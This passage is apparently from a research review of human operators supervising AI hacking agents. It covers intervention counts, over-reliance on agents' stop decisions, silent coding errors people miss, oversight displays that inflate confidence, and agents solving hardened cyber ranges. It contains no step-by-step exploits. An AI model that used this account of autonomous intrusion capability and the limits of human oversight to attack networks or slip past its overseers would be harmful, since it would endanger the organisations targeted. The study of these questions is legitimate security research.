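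Outright rejection also seems rare in other work with agents. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports that people discarded 1.0% of 627 main AI outputs, although they had 56.5% substantially revised. A person took over the work in 0.7% of 588 tasks that ran into difficulty. These figures come from participants' own accounts, and people may be less likely to record a task they abandoned.

### When to give up

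In Yu and colleagues' trial, two operators responded in opposite ways when their agents reported being stuck. One agent reported that it had exhausted the routes it had tried. Its operator told it to investigate further and then to search more broadly, and the agent gained another foothold and reached the internal network. In another run, the agent couldn't get deeper from its foothold and concluded that no viable opportunities remained. Its operator accepted this and stopped trying to get further in.

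Thirteen of the 20 operators reached the internal network with the same agent, so the network contained viable routes. The agent that stopped was wrong to conclude that there were none, though it may have been right that it could make no progress from where it was. Nobody can know whether it would have got in with more time. If stopping was a mistake, the operator relied too much on the agent's pessimistic conclusion.

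Stopping an agent too soon can do more harm than many small errors. Suppose it has a 20% chance of finding a route in the hours that remain. Stopping it removes that chance, which is about as harmful as 45 needless interventions that each have a 0.5% chance of ruining the run. Continuing would have cost little in this trial, because the testing time was fixed and model fees were low.

Persistence can also do harm, because time spent on a hopeless approach can't be spent on better ones. The contestants who kept refining unworkable solutions and the solo agent that kept working on a dead-end application needed to change their approach while continuing the task. The operator who asked for a broader search achieved this.

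Tang and colleagues found some evidence that persisting in this more flexible way helped contestants. Beginners who kept asking questions and recovered from failures scored higher than their peers. One of them had no experience in any puzzle category but solved several puzzles and came second among the contestants with no expertise. More able beginners may also be more persistent, so this doesn't prove that persistence raised their scores.

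The coder also marked 30 near misses, in which the AI gave almost the right flag or almost the right instructions. The contestant noticed the near miss in five cases and failed to notice it in four, and the coder couldn't tell in the other 21. Some contestants may therefore have abandoned a nearly finished solution.

On this evidence, operators seldom reject a hacking agent's good commands, so these rejections probably lower performance less than stopping at the wrong time does. However, the evidence that badly timed stops lower performance is thin. It comes mainly from two runs in one trial, and the agents in those runs had reached different points in the network.

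### Errors that produce no warning

An agent's claim that nothing is left to try is hard to check, because no error message appears if it is wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people catch similarly hidden mistakes in software. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed them but broke a requirement.

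Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors (39%). For 34 of the 43 errors they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence of whether they had fixed the error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the rest. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and beginners 17%, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better.

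Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of tasks, so suspicion was justified more often than it would be with a strong agent.

### Whether showing the evidence helps

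Designers often try to improve these judgments by showing users more of the agent's reasoning. *Waypoint* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, while sources could help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists the mere presence of citations, along with fluent writing, among what people mistake for signs of accuracy. Experienced developers also treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

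In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people judged answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. They saw some answers with an ordinary log of the agent's steps. For others, the display also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. The published averages imply these counts:

| | Ordinary log | Log with requirements and evidence |
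|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people identify wrong answers faster but not more often. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers, so the display may have slightly reduced under-reliance while leaving over-reliance unchanged. With 12 participants, a difference of two judgments could easily be chance. More worryingly, participants' confidence rose when the agent's answer was wrong. The display may have caused this by putting a green tick beside every requirement the agent classed as met, even when the agent was mistaken.

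Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Feedback on results looks more promising. Berger and colleagues examined three studies with data on individual trials and found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they received informative signals. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain part of that improvement.

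None of these experiments tested the decision to stop. To make that decision, an operator needs to know what the agent has left out. One participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. The paper suggests that displays could also summarise dead ends. When a hacking agent reports that no routes remain, a useful display would list the machines and services the agent had found but not examined, so that the operator could see whether the search was finished.

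## What operators add, and whether it shrinks as agents improve

Operators can also raise an agent's success by supplying something it lacks. In the records of hacking runs, they mostly do this by breaking unproductive loops, fixing things in the environment that the agent can't change, choosing among competing routes, and recalling earlier findings. Much of this help makes up for weaknesses in the model or the harness, so it should matter less as models and harnesses improve.

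### Loops, environments, routes and memory

Tang and colleagues trace most of their agents' failures to limits of the environment and to loops, in which the agent keeps retrying a wrong idea until its budget runs out. An operator can sometimes spot a loop without knowing what has gone wrong. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, one operator thought from experience that an attempt was taking too long and asked the agent to investigate. The agent diagnosed the problem, changed its approach and eventually took full control of an internal machine.

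Environment problems arise when a tool doesn't support the interaction a task needs, or when a firewall blocks a file. The agent may spend the rest of its budget trying to fix something outside its control, while an operator can install a suitable tool or fetch the file in minutes. The harness's maintainers can usually make the same fix permanent, so later runs won't need an operator for it.

Choosing among routes matters most when time is short. One of Yu and colleagues' operators had an agent that stalled on the same outer application as the solo agent. The operator sent it back to a different application, and from there it got into the internal network. Less helpfully, another operator told the agent to attack the network's gateway, a route that two testers without AI had used successfully. The agent lost time failing there, then moved on by itself and got in through the application that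 nearly everyone else used.

Agents also forget, or fail to use, what they have already found. Two operators asked their agents to check draft reports against earlier records, and both agents found results they had left out. In two runs, after a request to reconsider earlier observations, the agent found an exploitable weakness or a service it had overlooked. In Yu and colleagues' survey, 39.6% of AI users listed poor handling of complex environments and state among their most frequent problems, making it the most commonly chosen problem. "State" here includes logins, credentials and network paths that an agent must track over many steps.

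### Guiding an agent through its failures

The developers of the best agent in Tang and colleagues' contest retried the five puzzles it had failed, using a mode that let people watch the agent's progress and step in at important decisions. They solved two, which raised the agent's score from 4,900 to 5,700 and put it ahead of every human team.

One of the two puzzles involved a program that opened a window and asked for a password. The agent used up its budget trying to start the program in a sandbox that had no graphical display. In the retry, a person with relevant experience intervened three times, and the agent did the rest of the work. The person told the agent to study the program's code instead of running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code.

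This is good evidence that a little guidance can turn a failed run into a success. But the developers retried only the puzzles the agent had failed, so the retry couldn't show whether guidance would also make the agent fail puzzles it could solve alone. One such failure could have outweighed both gains. The scores imply that the two puzzles solved with guidance were worth 300 and 500 points, and that the agent had solved one 1,000-point puzzle alone. If the developers had guided all 17 puzzles and still gained the other two but lost that one, the final score would have been 4,700, lower than the agent's score without guidance.

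The guided attempt also gave the agent an extra try, and another unaided attempt might have succeeded too. If another solo attempt had a 20% chance of solving each of the five, it would solve two or more about 26% of the time. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the puzzle with the missing display, because the records show what blocked the agent and how the person got it past that. Even so, another solo attempt at that puzzle might have started with the code.

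If the developers had seen how the earlier attempts failed, they had another advantage over an operator in a live contest, who has to recognise a dead end as it happens. In a fairer test, people would guide the agent on a random selection of all the puzzles, including ones it normally solves, and the agent would also get the same number of extra attempts without guidance.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes a similar experiment. The researchers reran their agent, ARTEMIS, on four weaknesses that people had found on a university network and it had missed, trying five levels of hint for each. It found the weakness in seven of 12 runs with the three more detailed levels, but in only one of eight with the two vaguest, such as naming only the machine. With the right hint it could exploit all four, so its main difficulty was recognising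 them.

The hints came from people who already knew the answer. An operator facing an unfamiliar network can usually say only that a machine looks interesting, which is close to the vaguest hint in the experiment. The experiment therefore shows how much good information can help an agent, but operators probably have such information less often than the experiment implies.

### What 1,131 interventions did

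Yu and colleagues coded every substantive intervention by the 20 operators in their trial. An intervention could have more than one purpose, so the numbers in the first five rows, along with 40 corrections of errors, add up to more than the total:

| Purpose of the intervention | Number | Share of all | Agent kept its path | Agent switched path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer: set a target, method or next step | 544 | 48.1% | 55.3% | 38.6% |
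| Constrain: limit or stop the work | 243 | 21.5% | 54.3% | 44.4% |
| Inform: supply a fact or result | 196 | 17.3% | 74.0% | 21.4% |
| Approve: accept a proposal | 193 | 17.1% | 83.9% | 10.4% |
| Check: ask for information or verification | 146 | 12.9% | 81.5% | 17.1% |
| All interventions | 1,131 | 100% | 65.3% | 31.0% |

In the remaining 3.6% of cases, the agent kept its path and added another. An agent that stayed on its path may still have been following its operator, because operators often used instructions to choose the next step along that path. Some switches may also have happened without the operator's influence. The coders compared what the agent was doing before an intervention with what it did before the next one, and the agent may have abandoned its path by itself in that time.

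Each operator intervened between 8 and 182 times. Operators who intervened more tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The interventions may have raised the scores, but there are several other possible explanations.

Successful runs give operators more occasions to intervene. Of the 1,131 interventions, 346 came while operators were extending access they had already gained and 209 while they were preparing reports. These make up 49% of the total, and both kinds of work grow as a run achieves more. Testers' skill could also explain the correlation, if better testers intervened more and ran better tests for other reasons.

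In addition, 54.3% of interventions were replies to an agent that had paused for input. An operator who left the agent waiting would have recorded fewer interventions and got less work out of it, even if the replies contained nothing useful. Part of the apparent benefit of intervening may therefore come from ending a delay that supervision had caused.

The solo agent's result is another reason to doubt that interventions produced the high scores. It received none and still scored above the operators' average, although a single run is weak evidence. Among the operators, one scored 126 with 27 interventions and another scored 135 with 83.

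Researchers could run a much better test in a simulated network. They could save a copy of the network and the agent's conversation when an operator intervenes, then continue several copies with the operator's message and several without it. Comparing these runs would directly measure how often each message turned a failing run into a success and how often it did the reverse, though only for one message at a time.

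### Why rescues can become rarer

As agents improve, operators have fewer failing runs to rescue. The number can fall quickly in a long intrusion, because small gains at each stage multiply.

In a hypothetical intrusion with seven stages, all of which must succeed, an agent that completes each stage 85% of the time finishes 32% of runs. An operator who fixes half of the failures at every stage raises the success rate to 58%, a gain of 26 points. A better agent that completes each stage 99% of the time finishes 93% of runs alone, and the same operator adds only about three points. The break-even formula implies that even a small loss rate would then cancel the gain.

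Research suggests that many current agents are closer to the first case. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. Agents could often handle the separate stages of a penetration test, but they lost track of credentials, sessions and routes when moving from one stage to the next. In one benchmark, the success rate for the whole sequence was 31%. Agents also treated plausible output as proof that an action had worked, and passed the resulting errors on to other tools and agents.

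An attentive operator could help with these problems, but better software might solve them too. The review cites Incalmo, a research system that reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the strongest alternative succeeded in three. However, when the ARTEMIS researchers ran Incalmo on the university's live network, it stalled during early exploration and found nothing, which they blamed on its rigid plan of tasks. Software that replaces an operator's help in one kind of network may therefore fail in another, where a person could still adapt.

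The ARTEMIS experiment also shows that agents can be worse than people at some tasks and better at others. Ten professionals and several agents tested a network of about 8,000 machines. The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, with 95.2 points against 111.4 for the best professional. It missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found, because it had trouble with a graphical interface and reported minor problems on the same machine instead. But both versions of ARTEMIS found a weakness on an older server that all ten professionals missed. The professionals gave up when their browsers refused to load the server's pages, while ARTEMIS worked from a command line. An operator who insisted on the usual human method would have helped ARTEMIS on the first machine but hindered it on the second.

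ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025, so its difficulty with graphical interfaces may no longer be typical. The restarts by agents on the weaker Haiku 3.5 suggest that looping also depends on the model. On AISI's simulated company network, which has 32 steps, the average number completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and took no particular technical skill, so anyone who can pay for a longer run can now get some of the progress that once needed a capable operator.

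The strongest models still fail often enough to leave room for an operator to help. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on the easy challenges and 30% on the medium ones, up from 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody knows how many of the failures an operator could have prevented.

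### The institute's hardest range

Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved without human help, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route to its target. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) explains that AISI gave the agents only an objective. They formed and tested hypotheses about the network, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Agents had not behaved this way on any of AISI's earlier ranges.

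| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solves | No solves |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

These agents did much of what operators had done in other studies. They chose their own routes, repaired their own tools, and kept track of earlier results well enough to finish. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this range is probably at least 78%. If so, even a perfect operator could raise it by no more than 22 points, while a poor one could lower it by much more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network, so an operator could have raised its success rate but not lowered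 it.

AISI notes that a person steering the agent could still improve the results. On a range the agent always solves, the operator could only help it finish sooner or at lower cost, and an operator who watches throughout is unlikely to lower the cost. The ARTEMIS researchers put the price of a professional penetration tester at $60 an hour, so supervising a median GPT-6.2 Astra run from start to finish would cost $924, enough to pay for five more unsupervised runs. An operator who looks in occasionally would cost much less and might save the agent several hours, but nobody has measured this.

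The test also left out some of the work in which operators are most useful. A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines outside them. In Yu and colleagues' trial, the solo agent got stuck trying to get past the outer machines, while most of the human-directed agents succeeded. The Zero Energy agents had to find and exploit the router mistake themselves, which took some skill, but their success doesn't show that they could have got in by the intended route alone.

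The range's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and the agents had a single, precise goal. An operator might be more useful when defenders react, when the network contains years of accumulated oddities, or when someone has to decide which of several goals to pursue. The results are therefore strong evidence that agents no longer need an operator to get them unstuck on some difficult, well-defined intrusions, but much weaker evidence about open-ended ones.

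To find out whether the human contribution is shrinking, researchers would need to compare the effect of human direction with two models on the same tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, used part of this design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the stronger Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6.

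That comparison shows how much a better model improves the team. A hacking version would also need each model to attempt the tasks alone. The change in the human contribution would then be

(T − A)stronger model − (T − A)weaker model

A negative result would mean that human direction adds less, or subtracts more, with the stronger model. The tasks would have to be hard enough that the stronger model fails some of them without help. Otherwise, the human contribution would shrink because the test was too easy.

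### Chess as a precedent

Chess is the best-known case of people improving on a machine that could already beat them. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and chess programs, ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines could matter more than strength at chess. The range of scores among Yu and colleagues' operators, who all had the same agent, suggests something similar for hacking.

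It is harder to tell when this advantage ended. At a freestyle event in 2014, teams of people and programs won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42, but these totals are comparable only if both groups played the same number of games. A program playing alone reportedly won a similar event in 2017. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days for each move, most games now end in draws. The advantage therefore seems to have lasted at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory and to have largely disappeared by the late 2010s. No controlled experiment has established when it ended, because entrants in these events chose their own programs and hardware.

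Those choices also make the size of the early advantage uncertain. Freestyle chess players could run several programs, compare their suggestions and spend extra computing time on critical positions. Part of what they added was therefore extra computation, which a program playing alone could also have used. Studies of hacking agents have the same problem when the human-agent team and the agent working alone have different budgets.

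The chess precedent supports the idea that a ceiling limits what people can add. Two nearly perfect players will usually draw, so a human partner has almost nothing left to improve. GPT-6.2 Astra has reached a similar ceiling on Zero Energy.

People could stay useful for longer in open-ended intrusion than they did in chess. A chess program has the full board position and fixed rules, and it can practise on millions of complete games, each with a clear result. An intruder sees only part of a network, may not know whether an action worked, and may need a tool or a fact that isn't available from inside the system.

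Targets also get harder. Organisations repair the weaknesses that agents exploit, and AISI built harder ranges after a model completed The Last Ones. Agents can start failing again on harder targets, which gives operators a new chance to help. That help may have to come from what the operator knows about the target, since stronger agents will need less advice on technique. For example, someone who has worked at a company may know which old system its staff still rely on, which an agent may be unable to discover from the network.
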